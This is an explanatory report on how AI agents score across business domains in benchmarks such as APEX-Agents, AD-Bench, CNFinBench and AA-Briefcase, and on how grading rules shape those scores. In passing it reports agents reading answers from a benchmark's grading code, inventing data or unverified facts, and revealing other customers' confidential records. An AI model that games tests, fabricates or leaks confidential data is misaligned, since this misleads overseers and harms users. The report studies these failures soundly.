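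A campaign plan requires those decisions, but it fits no category in these benchmarks. The tests with proper marketing categories, such as CRM-Agent-Bench and AD-Bench, mostly measure structured marketing work. People who say that marketing is easier because it is creative have a different kind of work in mind.

### The orderings side by side

All results in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark and date | Measure | Results by domain | Marketing content |
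|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | Full-pass rate of the best agent in each profession | Banking 27.3, law 25.9, consulting 22.7 | No marketing profession |
| APEX-Agents, September 2026 | Mean score of the best agent in each profession | Law 67.9, consulting 67.3, banking 55.7 | No marketing profession |
| Agents' Last Exam, mid-2026 | Mean scores of two models | Computational mathematics and agriculture about 55–85, business and legal about 50–55, education below 25 | No separate score |
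| OmegaUse-OfficeVal, July 2026 | Mean score after penalties, five models | Financial data hard for most models; best model varies by domain | A little advertising administration |
| GDPval, February 2026 | Wins and ties against professionals | 74 for all occupations together | No marketing occupation |
| Remote Labor Index, February 2026 | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 4 for mostly multimedia projects | Product images and animations |

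The claim treats law and finance as a pair, but the results for the two differ. Law does not look especially hard for agents in any of these comparisons, even though an explanation based on rules should apply to it more than to almost any other profession. Law was close behind banking in January, slightly ahead of consulting in September and level with business in *Agents' Last Exam*.

There is more evidence that finance is difficult. Banking was last in the September results, and most models struggled with financial data in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. But banking was first in January, and its September ranking depends partly on which measure is used. A company planning to use agents for financial work has reason to test them carefully, but not to assume from these results that they will do worse there than elsewhere.

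The idea that open-ended work is easier has even less support. In January, consulting was not the easiest profession for any model. Creative projects had the lowest success rate in the Remote Labor Index, and loosely specified requests were among the harder ones in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. In the financial modelling tests in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, all 24 agents did worse on the items that required judgment. These results make it unlikely that open-ended work is generally easier, but they can't show that it is generally harder, because none of the tests varied structure while holding everything else constant.

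### Why figures from different benchmarks cannot be pooled

A legal score from one benchmark and an accounting score from another may not be comparable, even when they appear on the same page. Mercor's November 2026 page lists many benchmarks together. Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.4 percent on Harvey's legal tasks, 58.1 percent on a test of customer support at a bank, 71.5 percent on accounting and 82.4 percent on APEX-Agents. From these scores alone, law looks like the model's weakest domain by a wide margin.

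However, a third of the APEX-Agents tasks are also legal. Even if Gemini 4 Argon had scored 100 percent in both banking and consulting, it would have needed at least 47 percent in law to reach its average of 82.4 percent. Its real law score was probably much higher. The same model can therefore do well or badly in law depending on which benchmark's tasks it attempts. Harvey's benchmark grades finished documents, such as memos and marked-up contracts, typically against dozens of criteria. In the January version of APEX-Agents, seven out of eight legal tasks required only a written reply, and the average task had fewer than five criteria.

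The choice of measure alone can also create a gap. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5 percent on APEX-Agents but completed only 13.4 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts.

Dates matter almost as much, because agents are improving quickly. The best full-pass rate on APEX-Agents was 24 percent in January 2026, 30 percent in February and 68.6 percent in September, although the last figure is for the revised tasks. Most of the difference between a legal score from January and an accounting score from November could come from ten months of progress.

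The percentages also have different reference points. In GDPval, 50 percent means the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's half the time. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a score of 50 percent would be nearly twice what people achieved. *Agents' Last Exam* gives no human result alongside its mean scores, so they don't show whether a teacher would also fail the education tasks.

Comparing domains within one benchmark removes many of these problems if the agents, date and measure are the same, but it doesn't make the tasks equally hard. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Vidgen and colleagues then tested the same three models. If the consultants were better than the bankers at writing tasks that the models failed, consulting would look harder for agents even if everyday consulting work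 isn't.

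## What makes some business tasks harder for agents

Tasks within one domain can differ in difficulty more than whole domains do. In the January results for APEX-Agents, no model's success rates in banking, consulting and law were more than 15 percentage points apart. In AD-Bench, which covers only advertising data, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.8 percent at the easiest level to 61.4 percent at the hardest. A company can't predict much about how an agent will do on a task from the task's domain alone. The length of the task, the state of the files and the available software are often better predictors.

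### Easy and hard tasks in the same domain

Hu and colleagues sorted the AD-Bench requests by the complexity of an expert's solution, not by how often agents failed, so the levels could have turned out equally hard for agents. A typical easy request is for the total cost of all advertising accounts on the previous day. A typical hard one is to check whether the click-through rates of video and image ads both exceeded the threshold for excellence. For that, the agent has to look up the threshold, list the accounts, find the ads, retrieve their data, calculate two rates and compare them. It can't retrieve any data until it has the right account numbers, so an early mistake makes all the later steps wrong.

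All ten models did worse at the hardest level than at the easiest, by 28 to 63 points. In Claude's 52 failed runs, the researchers found 15 cases of using the wrong tools or using them in the wrong order, 15 of ignoring instructions (such as a date range in the request), ten of calculating incorrectly and eight of choosing the wrong settings for a tool. Even the hardest requests have a right answer, which an expert can reproduce from the platform's records. Results on structured work in this one domain therefore range from almost always right to wrong four times in ten.

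Financial tasks vary as much in difficulty. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on CNFinBench, which covers 29 types of financial task. The median model scored 81 out of 100 on questions about clearly structured company reports, 57 on writing financial text from long source material, and 42 on calculations with figures taken from prose. In the writing tasks, models often changed the source's tone or point of view.

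Reading a report was much easier for agents than writing, and doing a calculation was much harder, even though reading and calculation both have definite answers. Having a definite answer therefore doesn't explain the order of difficulty. The form of the inputs fits the results better, since the reports were well organised and the numbers for the calculation were scattered through sentences.

These scores are rough. CNFinBench grades different tasks in different ways, and the researchers limited answers to 512 tokens, or about 400 words, which may have cut off some calculations. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest calculation score, 91, so a low median doesn't mean that every model did poorly.

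### Length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this decline with the time horizon. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

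To estimate the horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that curve, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, 65 percent of one-hour tasks, and 35 percent of four-hour tasks.

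Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must explain why it always completes some tasks and never completes others.

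METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates time horizons from existing results on nine benchmarks. In programming, science questions and mathematics contests, leading models in 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that could handle a 100-minute programming task could handle an on-screen task of only about one to two and a half minutes.

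Agents have since improved so much that METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the gap may have changed too. METR also had few benchmarks for computer use and none for law, finance or marketing. Its comparison shows that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, but it can't be used to rank business domains.

Evidence suggests that task length often matters less in ordinary office work than in software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers by 41 language models to text-based tasks from across the US labour market. The workers judged 60 percent of the answers good enough to use without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. If success fell as steeply with length as it does on average in METR's software tasks,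 the same increase would cut a 60 percent success rate to about 17 percent.

The two sets of tasks differ in ways that could explain this. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a model received a written task and produced a written answer, so even a long task didn't require a long chain of actions. Workers judged whether a manager would accept the answer, whereas METR uses automatic tests. The relationship also varied by type of job, and in about half of the job families task length made no statistically significant difference.

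Among tasks with a substantial text component, average success in the same study ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. The low legal score is some evidence that legal work is hard for language models. But the gap between the two fields is only 19 points, little more than half the drop in success between the easiest and hardest advertising requests in AD-Bench.

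Human working time also predicts difficulty poorly when an agent has to use a screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, classifies tasks as easy, medium or hard for people by how long people take to complete them. Agents found 76 percent of the hard tasks hard, but they also found 44 percent of the easy ones hard. A person can drag a chart to a different slide in seconds, while an agent may misread the screen or miss the chart.

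Even in software, difficulty for agents rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

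Document length and price are even less reliable indicators of difficulty. METR found that questions about longer videos were barely harder, probably because answering them took the same number of steps. Similarly, a 100-page contract may be no harder than a 20-page one if the agent needs a single clause and can search for it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

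### Scattered or missing context

An employee who reviews a supplier's contract already knows where colleagues keep the amendments and what the two companies agreed last year. An agent has to realise that it needs this information and then find it, so it can fail at a review it would have done correctly if given the right documents.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and the people who do them for comparison are outsiders, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might finish it much faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to replace two hours of work by a company's own experts.

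The form of information can matter even when it is all in one document. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, had models extract 25 fields from each of 10,000 filings by US companies. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong and missing values. The average was 0.93 for financial figures such as revenue, which companies report in standard formats. It was 0.86 for executive pay, where a model must distinguish target pay from actual pay and interpret shares that executives receive over several years.

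The best models tested were from 2024, so current ones would probably score higher, but the pattern of errors is still informative. In one setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.929 and got every field right in 72 percent of filings. If its errors had been spread randomly across all fields and filings, it would have got all 25 fields right in only about 16 percent of filings. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in some filings, so the average score would mislead a company that mostly handles the difficult kind.

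Tasks are also harder when the information is spread over several steps. In CNFinBench, models scored an average of 15.4 points lower on multi-step tasks than on single steps. They were fairly good at choosing the right function of a financial system but worse at filling in its settings, partly because they mixed up units. In a multi-step task, the next step then uses the wrong number.

### Requirements nobody states

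Some requirements appear in neither the request nor the files, but a professional is expected to know them. In an example from the tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), released in October, Anna has moved out of her flat and plans to sell it. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024, so both dates qualify. But a good adviser would warn her that she could lose the exclusion if the sale fell through and she didn't find another buyer until after August 2027.

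OpenAI's Astra compared the two dates correctly but never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time. An agent that spotted the deadline half the time would miss it five times in a row in only about 3 percent of cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same rule settles both Anna's question and the one she should have asked. Astra could apply the rule, but it didn't look beyond the two dates in her request.

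In another task, a client who runs a silo service company believes it operates only in Alabama. The crews' job log shows work in five states, so the company may owe tax in all five. An agent that relies on the client's description could do every calculation correctly and still prepare the return for the wrong set of states.

Agents can also guess when they lack information. Opus 5.5 told a separating couple who wanted to divide their retirement accounts that they weren't legally married. The model hadn't verified this, even though its advice depended on it.

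DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments, with a median of 30 files each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8 percent of attempts. The pass rate doesn't measure how often agents miss unstated requirements, because they can also fail through bad arithmetic or a missed document, and an attempt must meet 95 percent of the criteria to pass. Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, chose which examples to describe.

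A better test would give agents the same files with two versions of the request, one stating the hidden requirement. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of confidentiality. They placed agents in a simulated company's customer management system and asked for things such as another customer's order details. The agents almost never refused. They refused more often when the researchers' instructions mentioned confidentiality, but often did worse at their ordinary tasks. Stating a requirement can therefore help, but long instructions about everything a professional would know may make agents worse at other work.

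### Back-and-forth with people

Benchmarks usually give an agent one complete request, but at work a sales manager might ask for "the usual discount" and mention only later that the customer is in another country. The agent has to notice that something is missing and ask a useful question instead of guessing, without wasting the manager's time on too many questions. It then has to combine the answer with the information it already has.

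CRMArena-Pro, from the software company Salesforce, measured how conversation affects agents' success on business tasks, using models from the first half of 2025. In the single-turn version, the agent received all the information at once. In the multi-turn version, a language model played a user with a particular personality who revealed the information bit by bit. Leading agents completed about 58 percent of single-turn tasks and 35 percent of multi-turn tasks. Current agents would probably do better at both, but the 23-point gap is unusually direct evidence that conversation makes business tasks harder.

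The benchmark also compares four skills: querying a database, finding information in text, checking compliance with company policy, and executing workflows (taking the action that a set of rules prescribes). The best agents scored above 83 percent on workflows in the single-turn version and did worse on the other three skills. Workflows and policy checks both depend on rules, so rules alone don't explain the difficulty. A policy check often requires an agent to compare several records with a separate policy document, so the information it needs is scattered.

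Simulated people can create difficulties that real colleagues wouldn't. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company with 17 coworkers. These coworkers sometimes missed messages, ended conversations too early or relied on outdated information, and the researchers fixed these faults before testing any agents. Without the repairs, an agent could have asked the right question and failed because nobody answered.

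### Software and the harness

Professional software is difficult for agents partly because much of it has a graphical interface. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with code can change a thousand cells with one command, but in a program it can operate only by mouse and keyboard, it has to recognise every button and click in the right place. METR reports that inaccurate clicks caused 75 percent of the failures the researchers examined in an early test of desktop use.

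Graphical software is the main tool for 34 percent of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, but Sun and colleagues found that most agents rarely used it and wrote scripts instead. Scripts can work for calculations, but not for tasks that require visual inspection. In one task, an agent had to open nine chest X-rays in a medical viewer and decide which of two readers had marked the diseased area correctly. It examined only a few closely, then relied on the coordinates of the markings. It produced all the required files in the right format but scored 33 percent.

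Tasks are sometimes harder because agents lack the necessary software. Brand and Burnham point out that one setup for the Remote Labor Index used Linux computers, and Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 aren't available for Linux. Agents had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Another setup encouraged them to generate videos with Veo 3, a Google model that often gets text in videos wrong. A marketing department might blame the resulting errors on the agent's design skills rather than on the video model.

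The organisers later installed more software and extended the original one-hour time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4 percent, so the short limit was not the main problem. But the results can't show how well agents would do with the programs the freelancers used.

The harness determines how an agent can use whatever software is available. Mak and colleagues compared five ways of giving agents access to the same office tasks. The two most different were a list of separate tools for operations such as reading a spreadsheet or sending a message, and a shell, a command line on which the agent can write and run its own code. These are the full-pass rates, in percent:

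| Agent's access | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools only | 24.1 | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| Shell only | 50.6 | 47.7 | 30.0 | 28.3 |

TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, look equally hard when agents use separate tools. When agents use a shell instead, they pass far more of the tasks on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. The shell raised mean scores by 22 to 25 points on TheAgentCompany and by only 5 to 7 on APEX-Agents. Software engineering scores rose most, and the type of access mattered least in corporate law. A company could therefore find a large gap between agents' performance on legal and technical work, or hardly any, depending on how it connects the agent to its systems.

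Part of the difference may come from the quality of the tools. TheAgentCompany had no ready-made list of tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 of their own. A shell also makes cheating easier. During development, some agents used the shell to read the answers in the benchmark's public grading code, so the researchers had to block access before the final tests.

Brand and Burnham predicted in February 2026 that agents would do better on APEX-Agents if they could write code directly. The benchmark's harness offered 79 tools, many of them unfamiliar wrappers around well-known software libraries. Mak and colleagues' results support the prediction, although the improvement was modest.

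Sun and colleagues tested 12 models in the same harness and found full-pass rates from 4.3 percent for Grok 4.3 to 21.1 percent for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. When they kept the model the same and changed the harness, the spread was 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 across five harnesses and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 across three. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness.

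That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the study included. The 12 models include some weak ones, while all the harnesses are well-engineered products. A company choosing between leading models would see a smaller spread in pass rates. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 passed 21.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 14.1 percent, a range of 7 points. Opus 4.7 varied about as much across harnesses, from 13.2 percent in Claude Code to 20.4 percent in Cursor.

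Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code:

| Type of failure | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy, including violated instructions | 30% |
| Missing domain knowledge | 25% |
| Work abandoned or incomplete | 17% |
| Wrong output format | 10% |
| Programming or calculation mistakes | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble with graphical software | 4% |

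They interpret this as evidence that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck, but in their own figures missing knowledge accounts for only a quarter of the failures, while bad strategies and unfinished work account for almost half. The classification instructions also excluded strategy errors caused by ignorance of the domain. A lawyer's checklist might help with missing knowledge, but it wouldn't stop an agent from giving up halfway through a task.

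The small share of failures attributed to graphical software may also be too low, since an agent that avoids a program can't make mistakes using it. The exact percentages are uncertain because one language model summarised each failed run and another assigned it to a category. The causes also overlap. An agent that misses an unstated tax deadline could lack knowledge or could have stopped looking too early.

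### Similar work in training

According to a popular argument, checkable work is easier for agents because developers can train models on it. In reinforcement learning, an important training method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A program can grade millions of attempts at a programming task, while an expert might need an hour to compare two campaign plans. Models therefore get much more practice at work that a program can check.

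The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this relationship the verifier's rule. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) summarises it as the claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If this is right, structure should usually help agents, but AlShikh and colleagues at Writer concluded the opposite from their simulation.

Differences between domains fit the argument fairly well. METR found long time horizons in programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check automatically. Mak and colleagues note that developers train leading models to use a shell, which may be one reason agents did better with it than with unfamiliar tools.

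DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 from the same base model, but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In CNFinBench, R1 scored 91.4 on financial calculations, against 60.5 for V3. On writing financial text, it scored 55.2, slightly below V3's 57.0. This fits the argument that such training produces large gains only on tasks where a program can check the answer. However, this is only one pair of models, and R1 also reasons at length before it answers, which helps more with arithmetic than with style.

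Besides letting agents practice, checkable tasks are usually better specified. To make a task checkable, a designer usually has to specify exactly what the agent should produce and supply everything it needs, which removes the missing context and unstated requirements that make other tasks harder. An agent might therefore do well on checkable tasks even if it had never trained on anything similar.

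A task can be checkable but still rare in training. Experts can write down the right answers to many tax questions, but to build an assignment, someone also has to invent the client, create the receipts and old returns, and define what counts as a good result. DAYJOB: Tax contains only 50 such assignments. Agents' low scores on it fit the argument if developers have built few similar tasks for training, but this is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

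Current models can do some work that no program can grade. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers accepted 60 percent of answers to mostly open-ended tasks. Models learn to write from huge amounts of human text and from people's ratings of their answers, so they can become good at office writing without automatic grading.

Training on a domain doesn't guarantee good results there either, so a company can't assume that a finance-tuned model will be better at financial work. The five finance-tuned models in CNFinBench did worse overall than the general ones, and they placed in the top three on a task only once between them. Most were smaller or older than the leading general models, so the comparison doesn't show that financial training is useless.

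Benchmarks may exaggerate how much better agents do on work that is easy to check. Developers can turn almost any automatically graded task into training material, so METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for agents than real work in the same domain. In follow-up research, it found that agents' results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program that passes every test may still be too untidy for a company to use, and a contract review that identifies every violation in the answer key may still be useless to the person who has to negotiate.

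## How grading rules raise or lower success rates

Even if an agent does equally good legal and marketing work, most of its contract reviews may fail a legal test with a long answer key because of small omissions, while marketing experts may accept most of its campaign plans.

### Five ways to grade the same work

In the campaign plan example, an agent has $200,000 to launch a small dishwasher for people in rented flats. A tester could grade its plan in five ways.

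| Method | Applied to the campaign plan | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | A program confirms that the budget adds up to $200,000 | Exact and complete output | Anything the designer can't turn into code, such as whether the idea is any good |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | A model marks criteria such as "explains why renters would want this dishwasher" | Covering the expected points | Good ideas that nobody expected |
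| Expert preference | Marketers choose between this plan and another one | Overall quality, including style | Whether either plan is good enough to use |
| Expert acceptance | A marketing director decides whether to run the plan as it is | Work that is ready to use | How far a plan is above or below the bar |
| Business outcome | The company runs the campaign and counts the dishwashers sold | Results the company wants | Why the campaign did well or badly |

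Automatic checks cost little to run and produce the same result for the same work every time. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, relies on them entirely. Artificial Analysis runs it on 657 tasks in six domains, including finance and marketing. Agents work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, and code then checks the resulting records. Few benchmarks grade finance and marketing by the same rule. But the test covers only marketing work that leaves records code can check.

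An LLM judge can grade prose, but it sees only what the tester provides. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the judges get the agent's finished files without the sources those files cite, and they are instructed to accept a citation if it is specific and well formed. An agent could therefore cite a contract page that contradicts its claim, and the judge would catch the error only if a criterion covered that fact.

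Grading by expert preference and grading by expert acceptance can give opposite results for the same plan. An experienced marketer may prefer the agent's plan to a junior planner's but refuse to run either, so the agent succeeds under preference and fails under acceptance. The reverse happens when both plans are good enough to run but the marketer prefers the junior planner's.

Some testers estimate whether people would accept an agent's work instead of asking them. FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to measure whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. The maintainers helped build the benchmark, but automatic tests and an LLM judge grade each change.

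### Why long rubrics produce low pass rates

Longer rubrics lower the full-pass rate even when the agent is just as likely to meet each criterion. An agent that meets each criterion 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 81 percent of tasks with four criteria, 49 percent with 14 and 5 percent with 60, which is about the average number of criteria per task in Harvey's legal benchmark.

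Failures on a task's criteria are usually correlated. For example, an agent that opens last year's policy by mistake may fail six criteria of a contract review at once. For a given mean score, this clustering raises the full-pass rate because the failures fall on fewer tasks. The table shows full-pass rates for an agent that meets 95 percent of criteria on average.

| Criteria per task | Independent criteria | Moderately correlated | All met or all missed together |
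|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 69% | 95% |

The middle column assumes that the agent's chance of meeting a criterion varies from task to task according to a beta distribution, with a correlation of one third between any two criteria for the same task. Criteria that conflict, such as brevity and completeness, can instead push the full-pass rate below the figure for independent criteria.

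The accounting results show how strong the correlation can be. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 percent of the criteria in APEX-Accounting. If the criteria were independent, with an average of 13.7 per task, it would have completed about 0.04 percent of tasks in a single attempt, but it completed 9.5 percent. Short rubrics explain some of the difference, since half of the tasks have ten criteria or fewer. But even ten independent criteria would give a rate of only 0.3 percent, so the failures must have clustered in certain tasks.

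Rubric length can also distort comparisons within a profession. Benchek and colleagues found that preparing schedules and accruals was the hardest of four types of accounting work for Fable, with a mean score of 51.0 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for data entry. But schedules average about ten criteria per task and data entry about 16, so schedules could easily come out as the easier of the two under an all-pass rule.

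On AA-Briefcase, two measures of the same work can give very different results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four simulated projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent must produce work such as financial models and board presentations from material that includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score, but it met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

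Fable's average rubric pass rate was much higher, at 56 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), published a month later. A manager who saw only that figure might expect more than half of the files to be ready to send, while the 3 percent alone might make the agent look useless. Newer models now lead the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which ranks them by Elo and so doesn't show how many tasks they complete.

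Success rates depend on what the criteria require as well as how many there are. Among the stronger models in AA-Briefcase, pass rates fell from about 55 percent on criteria that required only the prompt to about 40 percent on those that required five or more files. A designer can therefore make a domain look harder by replacing easy criteria with ones that require more searching, even if the total number stays the same.

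The best model can also change with the quality being graded, so a company that grades mainly on appearance could choose a model that gets more of the content wrong. In AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 met 51 percent of the criteria, while GPT-5.6 Sol met 41.8 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher rating for presentation, 1660 to 1471, which is based on judges comparing files from two models at a time.

Partial credit keeps long rubrics from having an extreme effect on scores, but the choice of criteria still matters. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test with about 70 weighted criteria per task. The test's main score counts only the harder criteria and excludes the basic ones that any good model should meet. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57 percent. If basic criteria made up half of the total weight and Fable met 95 percent of them,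 counting all criteria would raise its score to 76 percent.

These effects can make rule-governed domains look harder. A lawyer can turn a contract policy and a set of documents into dozens of definite criteria, and requiring all of them seems natural. Nobody can write that many for a campaign idea, so testers tend to ask for an overall judgment. The legal agent then fails if it misses one criterion, while the marketing agent can pass with a plan that has several weaknesses.

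GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long professional documents, partly avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis uses the all-pass rate as its headline result but compares the test's ten domains by mean score, which is much less sensitive to rubric length. However, unless the criteria are suitably weighted, missing a liability cap lowers the mean score no more than missing a formatting rule.

### Conditions that set the whole score to zero

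Some mistakes make the rest of the work worthless, so most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* use a rule that Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score. Under this rule, work that fails a precondition (the gate) gets zero, however good the rest is.

The average score under this rule is the share of results that pass the gate multiplied by the average quality of those results. If 70 percent of an agent's files pass and those files average 90 percent for quality, the agent scores 63 percent. An agent whose files all pass with an average quality of 63 percent gets the same score. Which agent is better depends on how easily someone can spot and repair a gate failure, so testers should report the gate pass rate separately.

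Even with a gate, the mean score and the full-pass rate can rank harnesses differently. On the easiest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 percent in OpenAI's Codex harness and 67.4 percent in ALE-Claw, a simplified harness that the researchers built. But it earned full marks on 38.1 percent of tasks in Codex and 32.8 percent in ALE-Claw. Codex is the better harness for someone who needs perfect files, but ALE-Claw may be better for someone who plans to fix them anyway.

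AutomationBench has a similar rule. Each task has objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. If the task is to email customers a discount, for example, a guardrail might be not to email anyone who unsubscribed. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

The legal benchmark is stricter than AutomationBench. An agent that meets 57 of 60 requirements would score 95 percent on an AutomationBench task if it broke no guardrail, but zero on a legal task. Artificial Analysis, in its version of Harvey's test, also checks every document against its sources and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

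The stricter rule may well be right, since an invented court decision can do a client more harm than no memo. A low legal score would then correctly show that much of the work is unsafe to use, but not that the agent is less skilled at law than at marketing.

Gates can also be too strict. Testers can check for this by grading human work that experts have accepted, which should rarely score zero. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the best human file scored zero on 29 of 100 tasks.

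### How a judge's errors create a gap between domains

An LLM judge can fail good work or pass bad work. Its sensitivity is the share of good results that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad results that it fails. If p is the true success rate, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks in both law and marketing, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 in both. In law, an answer key helps the judge find mistakes, so its specificity is also 0.95. The observed success rate is 0.475 + 0.025, or 50 percent, because the two kinds of error cancel out. In marketing, a weak plan can sound convincing, so the judge's specificity is only 0.80. The observed rate is 0.475 + 0.10, or 57.5 percent, which makes the agent appear 7.5 points better at marketing than at law.

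False passes matter most when success is rare, because the judge has more bad work to pass by mistake. If the true success rate is 5 percent, the measured rate is 9.5 percent with the more accurate judge, nearly double the true rate, and almost 24 percent with the less accurate one.

Testers can correct for these errors with a sample graded by experts. They draw a random sample of results from each domain and have experts grade them by the same pass rule, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the formula for the true rate:

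p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, experts grade 200 marketing results and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passed 95 of the good ones and failed 80 of the bad ones. If it passed 57.5 percent of all the marketing results, the corrected rate is (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 50 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

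The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample. With 100 bad results in the sample, the specificity could easily be off by four points in either direction, which would put the corrected rate between about 47 and 53 percent. The uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad work equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

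The APEX-Accounting judge's marks on individual criteria need little correction. Benchek and colleagues had three experts mark 1,687 criteria, and by majority vote the work met 820 of them. The judge passed 799 of those, a sensitivity of 97.4 percent, and failed 839 of the other 867, a specificity of 96.8 percent. Correcting for these error rates leaves Fable's mean score at 56.4 percent and lowers that of the weakest model, Qwen3.5, from 24.4 to about 22.5 percent. The correction for Qwen3.5 is less certain because the sample included none of its work.

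Even an accurate judge can cause large errors under an all-pass rule. If this judge's mistakes are independent, it would recognise a perfect result with 14 criteria as perfect only about 70 percent of the time, because a single wrong verdict fails the whole result. The figure would be 90 percent with four criteria and 21 percent with 60. A long legal rubric can therefore lower the success rate by giving both the agent and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Accuracy on single criteria is not enough to correct a full-pass rate, so experts have to grade whole results.

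Judges may also favour models from their own company, in which case a judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on which agent did the work. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this in AA-Briefcase by dividing the criteria among judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same judge always grades a given criterion, so the same mix of judges grades every agent.

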